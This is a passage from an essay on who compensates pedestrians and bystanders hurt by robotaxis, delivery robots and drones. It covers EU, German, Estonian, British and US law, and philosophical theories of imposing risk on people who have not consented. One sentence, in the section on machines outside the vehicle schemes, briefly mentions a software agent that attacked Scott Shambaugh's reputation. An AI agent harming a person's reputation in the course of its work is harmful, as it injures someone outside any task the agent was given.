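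Any natural person harmed by a defective product may claim compensation, whether or not they bought or used it, a right that American bystanders had to win through the courts. The harm can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, or the loss of property or data that the victim did not use solely for work.

The directive expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. A company that builds robots for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a delivery firm can be liable even if it never sells its robots. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a fault arose after the product left the factory if the cause was an update under its control or the lack of a necessary safety update. Under this rule, Amazon would have been responsible for a software update like the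 one that made its drones shut off their propellers in the rain.

A product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. This test should suit bystanders better than one based on what buyers expect, because a pedestrian is entitled to expect a robot not to reverse into her, even if its buyer knew it might. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning and any recall.

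The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm.
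- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the defect is established and typically causes that kind of harm, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm. If proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, as it can be with complex technology, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. This matters most in countries such as Germany, whose courts normally require something close to certainty. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

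The Arizona robot reversed towards a fallen woman although nothing was visible in front of it, which might qualify as an obvious malfunction. The prediction error in Uber's test car could not be seen from outside, so a victim would have needed to rely on the disclosure rule or the presumption for complex technology.

The directive also gives the victim more protection when several parties are to blame, because a manufacturer's liability does not fall when a third party contributed to the harm. In Florida, Tesla owed only a third of the compensation for the crash that killed Naibel Benavides because the jury mostly blamed the driver. Under the directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the whole amount and have to recover the driver's share itself.

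Manufacturers normally owe nothing if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while they controlled the product. Governments may remove this defence in some cases. The argument for keeping it is that liability cannot encourage a company to fix a fault nobody could find, but the defence leaves the victim to bear the loss.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation in negligence claims involving AI, including claims against companies that use an AI system they did not make. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims against these companies therefore still depend on each country's law.

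### Germany's keepers and Estonia's remote drivers

National traffic law often gives a pedestrian a simpler claim than product law. In Germany, the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually the person or company that runs it and bears its costs, must pay for injuries arising from its operation. The victim does not have to prove fault or a defect, and the only general exception is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event. A pedestrian stepping into the road does not qualify, so the keeper would usually owe some compensation even if the car had driven perfectly.

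German law generally limits this liability to €5 million per accident, or €10 million if automated driving caused the harm. An adult's own carelessness can reduce the payment, sometimes to nothing. But in ordinary traffic accidents, the law does not hold children under ten responsible for theirs. A nine-year-old who ran into a robotaxi's path, as in Santa Monica, would therefore normally receive full compensation.

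Germany's rule comes closest to George Fletcher's principle that people who expose others to a risk those others don't pose to them should pay for the resulting harm. It also avoids the oddity of treating robotaxis more strictly than human-driven cars, because the keeper is liable in the same way for both.

Under Estonian law, a remote operator who steers a taxi counts as its driver and bears full responsibility for it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* (2026). On 23 July 2026, a taxi run by Bliq collided with another car at a junction in Tallinn. Its operator, about 15 km away, had stopped at a red light and then driven on through the junction. Nobody was hurt, and Bliq blamed human error.

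This rule makes sense when a remote human is driving. It would be unfair to someone who only advises an automated car, the role Britain's pilot rules require, because that person cannot control the car from moment to moment. It could also repeat the problem in Tempe, where the individual faced punishment but the company that designed the job did not.

The person the law calls the driver is not necessarily the one who compensates the victim. A remote worker may be unable to pay for a serious injury, so an injured pedestrian depends on the vehicle's insurance. Estonian civil law separately makes the possessor of a motor vehicle liable for harm caused by its operation, even if no one proves fault. Germany and Estonia may therefore treat an injured pedestrian more similarly than their rules on remote staff suggest.

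### One pedestrian and three claims

Suppose a robotaxi with nobody aboard hits a woman who is looking at her phone as she crosses a street. Her injuries cost her £50,000. The table assumes that all her losses qualify for compensation and that she can prove what each system requires.

| | British scheme | EU product claim | US negligence suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must prove | The car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident | The car was defective and the defect caused her injury, though a court may presume either | The company failed to take reasonable care and this caused her injury |
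| Who pays first | The car's insurer | The manufacturer | The company or its insurer, after a settlement or judgment |
| She was not to blame | £50,000 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| She was 20% to blame | £40,000 | About £40,000, depending on national law | £40,000 in most states, nothing in a few |
| She was 60% to blame | £20,000 | £20,000 or less, depending on national law | Nothing in most states, £20,000 in some |

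If she was 20 per cent to blame, the amounts are nearly the same, but the British claim is much easier to prove because she does not need the car's prediction logs or an expert on its software. If the insurer later shows that a defect caused the crash, it can recover its £40,000 from the manufacturer. If it cannot, she keeps the money and the insurer bears the loss. The Act sets no deadline for payment, though, and an insurer can still dispute the cause of the accident, her share of the blame or the size of her losses.

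The EU claim might depend on the evidence the company has to disclose. If its logs showed that the car detected her three seconds before impact but treated her as stationary, she would have a strong case. She would probably lose if they showed that the car had responded as well as anyone could expect. In most EU countries she would then do better to claim from the car's motor insurer under national traffic law.

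In the United States she would have to prove negligence, or a defect if she also brought a product claim. American injury lawyers commonly take about a third of what they recover, which would reduce £40,000 to about £26,700 before expenses. Expert evidence on an automated driving system could cost more than her whole loss, so a lawyer might refuse the case unless the company was likely to settle. The huge award in the Tesla case is a poor guide to the prospects of someone with a broken leg.

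The gap widens if another driver is mostly to blame. Suppose the woman did nothing wrong, a hit-and-run driver was 70 per cent responsible and a defect in the robotaxi accounted for the rest. In Britain she could claim the full £50,000 from the robotaxi's insurer, and under the EU directive she could claim it from the manufacturer. Under Florida's rule the robotaxi company would owe only £15,000. She would have to find the other driver to recover the remaining £35,000.

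### Machines outside the vehicle schemes

The British scheme does not cover a pavement robot unless the government lists it as a self-driving motor vehicle. Someone knocked over by an unlisted robot must prove that a person or company was negligent, or that the robot was defective under British product law. That law still follows the EU's 1985 rules and lacks the presumptions in the EU's new directive. Germany's keeper liability also generally exempts motor vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h. The exemption does not apply to some approved autonomous vehicles, but a slow delivery robot might not qualify as one.

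This makes some sense, because slow, light robots are much less dangerous than cars. But a £50,000 loss is the same whichever machine causes it, and a pedestrian would find a robot's software as hard to investigate as a car's. If serious injuries are as rare as the delivery companies suggest, requiring their insurers to pay first should cost little. Britain could extend the rule to pavement robots without putting them through the full approval process for cars.

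People under a delivery drone are probably better protected. Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner liable for damage on the ground even without proof of negligence, and the rule appears to cover drones.

None of the vehicle schemes covers software agents. The European Union's directive covers software but not reputational damage, so it would not have helped Scott Shambaugh unless the agent's attack had caused a medically recognised psychological injury. It also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A stranger harmed by an agent built on such software would usually have to claim against whoever ran the agent.

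## Public-road testing as an experiment without consent

Medical researchers must establish that they may put people at risk before they begin a study. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) argue that companies testing robots on the street should have to do the same. This requirement is separate from liability law, which determines who pays after a machine has hurt a bystander. They point out that even during the Covid-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine widely while still testing its safety. Yet Uber tested unfinished driving software among pedestrians in Tempe, where one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg.

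### Three principles from medical research

Millar and Heppner call a technology safety-critical if its use poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing. The definition covers harm from normal use as well as from failure. It applies whatever the manufacturer calls the product, so it includes the driving features that Tesla releases as "beta" versions, a software term for products that still need testing by many users. Millar and Heppner propose three principles for testing such technologies:

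- **Informed consent.** The company tells people that they are subjects of an experiment, explains its purpose and foreseeable risks, and gives them a meaningful chance to opt out. A typical licence agreement would not be enough.
- **Standard of care.** Doctors who test a new treatment may not normally withhold the best proven one. On the road, Volvo's factory emergency braking was the standard of care, and Uber switched it off.
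- **Adverse event reporting.** Drug companies must report serious reactions to their products. Robot developers could likewise publish the harm their tests cause, and the industry could agree on a level of harm at which testing stops.

Millar and Heppner argue that if two technologies pose similar risks, society needs a reason to protect the test subjects of one and not the other. They do not ask for randomised trials or onerous testing before release, and they leave open whether the principles should be industry practice, technical standards or law.

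The standard of care would probably make the most practical difference, because it protects pedestrians without requiring anything of them. A test car would keep its factory safety features unless the company could show that its own software was at least as good. International guidelines for medical research contain a similar exception for new treatments. Uber could not have shown this about its software in 2018. Waymo probably could now, given its injury record, although that depends on whether its software is compared with an average driver, an attentive driver or a modern car with automatic braking.

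### Where the analogy with patients breaks down

Pedestrians can refuse to take part in a road test only by staying off the road, whereas a patient who declines to join a trial still gets the ordinary treatment. No company could get signed consent from everyone its cars will pass, and it could honour an opt-out only if its cars could recognise the people who had opted out. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential" to research on human beings, a rule that would end all testing on public roads if applied literally.

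Requiring the actual consent of everyone exposed to a risk would also end much of ordinary life. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that any resident could then veto anyone else's driving, and a driver could veto the resident's coal fire because the smoke is a danger to health. The result would be "a society of stalemates". Pedestrians have never consented to human drivers, so their lack of consent cannot be a decisive objection to robotaxis without also being one to human drivers.

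Bhargava and Berkey argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that if automated cars were as easy to get as ordinary ones, as useful, about as cheap, and less dangerous to other people, driving yourself would be like driving drunk. You would be imposing a significantly higher risk on others when you had an equally good alternative. Their argument is about cars that can drive anywhere without human attention, which today's robotaxis cannot do.

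Millar and Heppner still have a good reply, because an experiment differs from an established activity. Researchers know how often human drivers injure people, but nobody knew the rate for Uber's software in 2018. Hansson distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. He adds that for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be most of the danger. A company that tests in public exposes bystanders to that uncertainty so that it can learn.

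Emergency medical research is a closer parallel than the ordinary trial, because American rules allow some of it on patients who cannot consent, such as people in cardiac arrest. The condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research must have a reasonable chance of benefiting the patients themselves. Researchers must also consult the community, announce the study in advance and have an independent committee monitor the data. A road test would not meet the medical conditions, since it offers a healthy pedestrian no direct benefit, but community consultation, advance notice and independent monitoring would work for road tests too.

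### Substitutes for individual consent

The most common substitute for bystanders' consent is public authorisation, where an elected government or its regulator permits the test. Officials can demand evidence, attach conditions and answer to voters for the result. The value of authorisation depends on what they check. Arizona did not review a safety plan before letting Uber test, and Britain will treat a local licensing authority as consenting to a robotaxi service if it does not respond within six weeks.

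A local vote would give the people exposed more say in the decision. However, a majority who expect to benefit from the service can outvote a minority who bear most of the danger, and children and visitors have no vote.

Surveys can include more people, but they have a similar weakness. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a sample of Germans to position an automated car between two other road users. A smaller gap meant a higher chance of a collision, which would kill everyone involved. On average, respondents moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it and gave cyclists slightly more room. They made similar choices when they imagined themselves inside the automated car, even though this raised their own risk. Krügel and Uhl suggest that software trained on such judgments could express an aggregate consensus. But only 1,807 of 4,104 participants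 answered both comprehension questions correctly and stayed in the study. Respondents also had to divide the risk and could not refuse it, and the average German's willingness to accept a narrow gap does not establish that a cyclist has consented to one.

Notifying people about road tests is more respectful than keeping the tests secret, and some people can respond by choosing another street. But notice is a poor safeguard for residents, who have to use the street to get home. It could also harm them if a company argued in court that the injured person had been warned. A law requiring notice should therefore specify that a warning does not reduce the company's duties.

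Independent review protects people whether or not they have a vote. Specialists can assess a safety plan that most residents would struggle to understand, and they can refuse a test that the company wants to start. They need access to the company's data and should not depend on the company for income.

Stopping rules set in advance how much harm will end a test, so that nobody has to decide under commercial pressure. But injuries are too rare to show quickly whether a fleet is dangerous. Suppose a company plans to drive 500,000 miles on roads where human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the figure in Waymo's benchmark. Human drivers would average about 1.9 injury crashes over that distance. A rule that stopped the test at the fifth injury crash would stop a fleet as safe as human drivers about 4 per cent of the time, and a fleet twice as dangerous only about a third of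 the time. A better rule would also count warning signs, such as running a red light or passing a stopped school bus, and would pause the test after any single event that revealed a serious fault.

Guaranteed compensation makes up for some of the harm when other safeguards fail. It is a poor substitute for consent, because most people would not agree to lose a leg for the compensation they would receive. But the case for paying without proof of fault is stronger for someone who never agreed to the test than for a volunteer.

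A public-road test needs some measures that give the community some say (authorisation, votes and notice) and some that protect individuals whose objections are overruled (review, stopping rules and compensation). If a city could insist on only a few, the protections for individuals should come first, because the people most at risk are often those with the least political influence.

### What the 2026 checklist asks of researchers

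Some researchers already use several of these substitutes. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) is based on the researchers' own field studies and on interviews with six other specialists. It sorts 48 topics by phase (before, during and after a deployment) and by whether they concern the robot, the people or the public site.

Before a study, researchers should test the robot in the laboratory and at the site, get approval from the site's authorities, put their plans through ethics review and inform the public. During the study, someone must be there to handle the robot, and passers-by need a way to contact the team, for instance to have recordings of themselves deleted. Afterwards, the researchers should tell the public what they learned. Liang and colleagues also describe a deployment in a university building where more people turned up than expected.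 The robot, which nobody had tested in such a crowd, had to move more than planned, and one of its motors overheated.

The checklist is voluntary advice for academics. Its compensation provisions cover payment to people who help with a study, not damages for anyone the robot hurts. A university team with one slow robot may therefore go through more ethical review than a company with hundreds of them. A city could fix part of this by requiring commercial permit holders to provide the contact route, run the site tests and publish the report.

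### Nozick and Thomson on rights against risk

Moral philosophers have tried to explain when people may impose risks on others. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick pictures each person's rights as a boundary and asks whether others may cross it if they compensate the person inside. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. Nozick counts an act as forbidden if society punishes the person who does it as well as requiring compensation.

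If people may cross others' boundaries as long as they pay compensation afterward, everyone has to live in fear, and those who were frightened but not harmed get nothing. But if society forbids every act that might cross a boundary, hardly anyone can do anything. Nozick therefore held that society may prohibit some risky activities but must compensate people whom the prohibition puts at a disadvantage. For example, a person with epilepsy whom the law bars from driving might have a claim to the cost of taxis. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that Nozick used the same reasoning to defend a minimal state, which may stop people from enforcing their own rights dangerously but must compensate them for that restriction.

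Applied to road tests, this would let a company proceed if it fully compensated everyone it injured. But no payment could fully compensate for the worst harms, such as Herzberg's death.

Nozick also saw that a theory of rights has difficulty with small probabilities. If you have a right that I do not kill you, it is unclear whether I violate it by creating a one-in-a-million chance of your death. As Hansson recounts, Nozick objected that a probability cut-off, though convenient, fits badly with a tradition in which stealing even a pin violates someone's rights. If even the smallest harm counts, it is hard to see why a small probability of harm should not.

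In "Imposing Risks" (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson considers someone who turns on a stove and accidentally causes a neighbour's death. Thomson held that the person was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. This view is attractive for road testing because it explains how a company could be allowed to run a test and still owe something to the person it hurts. Critics reply that the two judgments contradict each other, since turning on the stove caused the death.

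According to an account from Stockholm University, Thomson also thought a right against risk would need a threshold to avoid forbidding everything. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of a neighbour making toast. The chance that this starts a fire and kills you is perhaps one in billions, so a right against *high* risks would permit making toast but forbid Russian roulette.

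A risk threshold works well for single acts but poorly for fleets, because a company can divide a large risk into millions of trips that each fall below it. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines an alternative in which rights are not absolute but every infringement creates a duty to compensate. This works better for fleets, but it brings back Nozick's problem that people who are killed cannot be compensated.

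### Hansson's fair system of risks

Hansson starts from the claim that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right. He then tests a series of rules to find when they do.

The first rule, which is the usual method of risk analysis, allows a risk whenever the benefit outweighs it, so it lets one person suffer for another's gain. Requiring that the benefit to the *exposed* person outweigh the risk is too strict. Hansson gains nothing from a particular stranger's driving in Stockholm, so this rule would let him stop it.

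The solution is to look at exchanges of risk. If everyone may drive, each person accepts some danger from the others and gets the same freedom in return. People can also exchange different risks, as when you live beside a factory whose product you never use and someone far away lives beside one whose product you do use. Hansson's fourth rule therefore permits exposing someone to a risk if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

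A system could benefit everyone and still be unfair if it gave one class safe work and large benefits, and another class dangerous jobs and lives only slightly better than they would be without any society. Hansson's final rule therefore requires the system to be *equitable* as well as advantageous to the person exposed.

This standard suits bystanders better than a right of veto or a count of injuries. A company would have to show the pedestrian how she benefits, and could not just point to the benefits for its passengers. The standard resembles George Fletcher's legal argument about risks that victims do not impose in return, but it lets other benefits make up for the imbalance.

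The rule's weakness is that Hansson, who calls it preliminary, does not settle how widely to draw the boundary of a "system". A robotaxi company could say that its cars belong to the whole modern economy, which benefits nearly everyone, and so justify almost any risk. A resident could reply that the system is the fleet on her street, which does not benefit her. A regulator should probably draw the boundary around road transport in one area, where it can measure both the risks and the benefits.

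### Scanlon, Frick and the single strongest complaint

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only reasons that matter to some individual count as grounds for rejecting a principle, and people cannot add their objections together. A million mild headaches therefore never outweigh one death, because no single headache sufferer has as strong an objection as the person who would die.

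Risk complicates the comparison because people can complain about either their prospects beforehand or what actually happens to them. Scanlon at first compared outcomes, which philosophers call the *ex post* view. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, shows how restrictive this can be. Suppose ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts. About ten of them will be hurt. Losing an arm is grounds for a stronger complaint than having a holiday cancelled, so the *ex post* view seems to forbid air travel.

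*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the *ex ante* view, on which we should compare people's prospects and discount each complaint by its probability. In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. A second gives every child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the second vaccine, but Frick favours it because it is the better bet for each child. Afterwards, the doctors could tell every family that they had done what was best for that child given the evidence at the time. Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

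The justification fails if somebody already knows who will lose. Frick would reject a third vaccine that saved 999,000 children but was certain to fail for 1,000 identified ones. Rüger (2018) argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that this gives too much weight to ignorance. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at one of them or at the other 25. The one is behind ordinary glass and would die. The 25 are behind thicker glass and would survive but be disfigured, which would lower their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5 on a scale where death is 0.

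If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, every hostage has an expected wellbeing of about 9.6 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.5 if he shoots at the others. The prospect view then requires you to let her die, although hiding who is in the box doesn't change what either choice would do to her. This is a serious objection to applying the prospect view to robotaxis, because a company could make its risks look more acceptable by not finding out who bears them.

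Endörfer raises a different objection, about compensation after the harm. If the only complaint that matters is a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm, the company seems to owe each person a one-millionth share of the damages and nothing more to the farmer who loses an arm, which he calls callous. An outcome view can require the company to compensate the farmer fully, and it need not forbid air travel if the company does so.

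James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the choice between comparing outcomes and comparing prospects as a dilemma. Comparing outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while comparing prospects may turn contractualism into the cost-benefit analysis it was meant to replace. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they live under. That seems right for bystanders, who have an interest in being safe and a separate interest in not depending on luck, but it leaves open the hard question of how much weight to give each.

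### The German rules and the distribution of risk

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had to turn ideas like these into rules for licensing cars. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission wrote 20 rules, and the German cabinet adopted a plan to implement the results, as Traffic Technology Today reported.

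The second rule allows licensing only if the balance of risks is positive. If it is clearly positive, unavoidable remaining risks do not justify keeping the cars off the road, and introducing the cars may even be a moral duty. But the same rule gives the protection of individuals priority over "all other utilitarian considerations".

The ninth rule covers unavoidable accidents. The software must not choose between people by age, sex or health, or offset one victim against another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help create a traffic risk "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". For instance, a robotaxi should not swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its passengers.

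The two rules can seem to conflict, because balancing risks means adding them up across people, which the ban on offsetting forbids. They are easier to reconcile if the balance is used to decide whether to license a type of car and the ban applies to what the car does in an emergency. Neither would then cover ordinary driving, in which a car also shifts risk between people, for example by how much room it gives a cyclist. The commission's fifth rule partly addresses this by calling for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Its twelfth calls for public information and review by an independent body, two of the substitutes for consent.

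Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that fairness rules out selling cars that always put their occupants first, even if total injuries fall and even though many buyers would prefer such cars. Wealthier people would get most of the extra safety, while poorer people, still in ordinary cars, would bear more of the remaining danger. In one of his cases, an automated car can keep to its lane, with a 90 per cent chance that a bus carrying 31 people goes over a cliff, or steer into a wall, with a 10 per cent chance that its single occupant dies. A car that always protected its occupant would keep to its lane.

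The principle is persuasive, but he developed it mainly for people in other vehicles. Robotaxis also somewhat weaken the link with wealth, since a person can buy a ride without buying the car. Pedestrians have a stronger claim than other motorists because they impose so little risk in return.

### One town under each theory

Suppose robotaxis cut serious road injuries in a town of 100,000 people from 50 to 20 a year but raise them from 2 to 3 among its 5,000 pupils. These figures are long-run averages, and the town-wide totals include the pupils.

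| Group | Injuries a year without robotaxis | Injuries a year with robotaxis | Change in each person's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pupils | 2 | 3 | Up by 20 in 100,000 |
| 95,000 others | 48 | 17 | Down by 33 in 100,000 |
| Whole town | 50 | 20 | Down by 30 in 100,000 |

A real town would struggle to get these figures. With so few injuries among pupils, it would probably need more than ten years of records to tell whether an increase from 2 to 3 was due to chance.

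The robotaxis do better on a simple count of injuries, and they also pass the German test of a positive balance. Nozick would not accept that sparing 31 people an injury justifies harming a pupil, but he might allow the service if the company could fully compensate those it hurt. The company would have to compensate every pupil its robotaxis injured, because nobody could tell which of them a human driver would have spared.

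A risk threshold of the kind Thomson considered gives no clear answer, because the result depends on whether risk is counted per trip or per year. If the fleet makes two million trips a year, each trip adds a risk of about one in ten billion for each pupil, which is less than the risk from a neighbour making toast. Over a year, the added risk for each pupil is one in 5,000.

Frick's view favours the robotaxis here, because a ban would add more risk for each of the others (33 in 100,000) than it would remove for each pupil (20 in 100,000). But the result depends oddly on the size of the town. If the same 31 avoided injuries were spread over more than 155,000 people, the robotaxis would reduce each person's risk by less than they add to each pupil's, and Frick's view would favour a ban. The outcome view is less restrictive here than it was about air travel, because a ban would also leave people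 seriously injured. The complaints on each side are therefore equally grave, and Scanlon let the number of people on each side decide such ties.

A child who spends 12 years at school takes on an extra risk of about 240 in 100,000, and would make up for it after roughly seven years as an adult in the same town. Over a lifetime, the system therefore works to most pupils' advantage, as Hansson requires. It is still doubtful whether the system is equitable, because children bear the extra risk first, and a child who is badly hurt may never enjoy the benefit.

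Now suppose the town can keep robotaxis away from schools when pupils arrive and leave. Injuries among pupils fall back to 2, but human drivers take over some trips and injuries among everyone else rise from 17 to 19. The total is 21 instead of 20, and the theories part more sharply:

| View | Should the town adopt the limit? |
|---|---|
| Count all injuries | No, because it causes one more |
| Outcome view, with numbers as a tie-breaker | No, for the same reason |
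| Frick's prospect view | Yes, because each pupil gains 20 in 100,000 and each other person loses 2 |
| Hansson's fair system | Yes, because pupils no longer pay for other people's safety |
| Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving | Probably, because cars should endanger vulnerable people as little as possible |

John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes the underlying conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, discusses a compromise in which many lesser harms can outweigh a grave one as long as they are not trivial. This compromise does not help much here because the injuries are equally serious on both sides.

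The case for the limit is stronger. It keeps pupils as safe as they were before the robotaxis came, and everyone else is still far safer, with 19 injuries a year instead of 48. Without the limit, there would be two fewer injuries among adults but one more among children, who had no vote on the robotaxis. But if keeping the cars away from schools caused ten more injuries elsewhere, it would be hard to tell those ten people that fairness to pupils required it. In that case, the town would do better to slow the cars down near schools or pay for more crossing guards.
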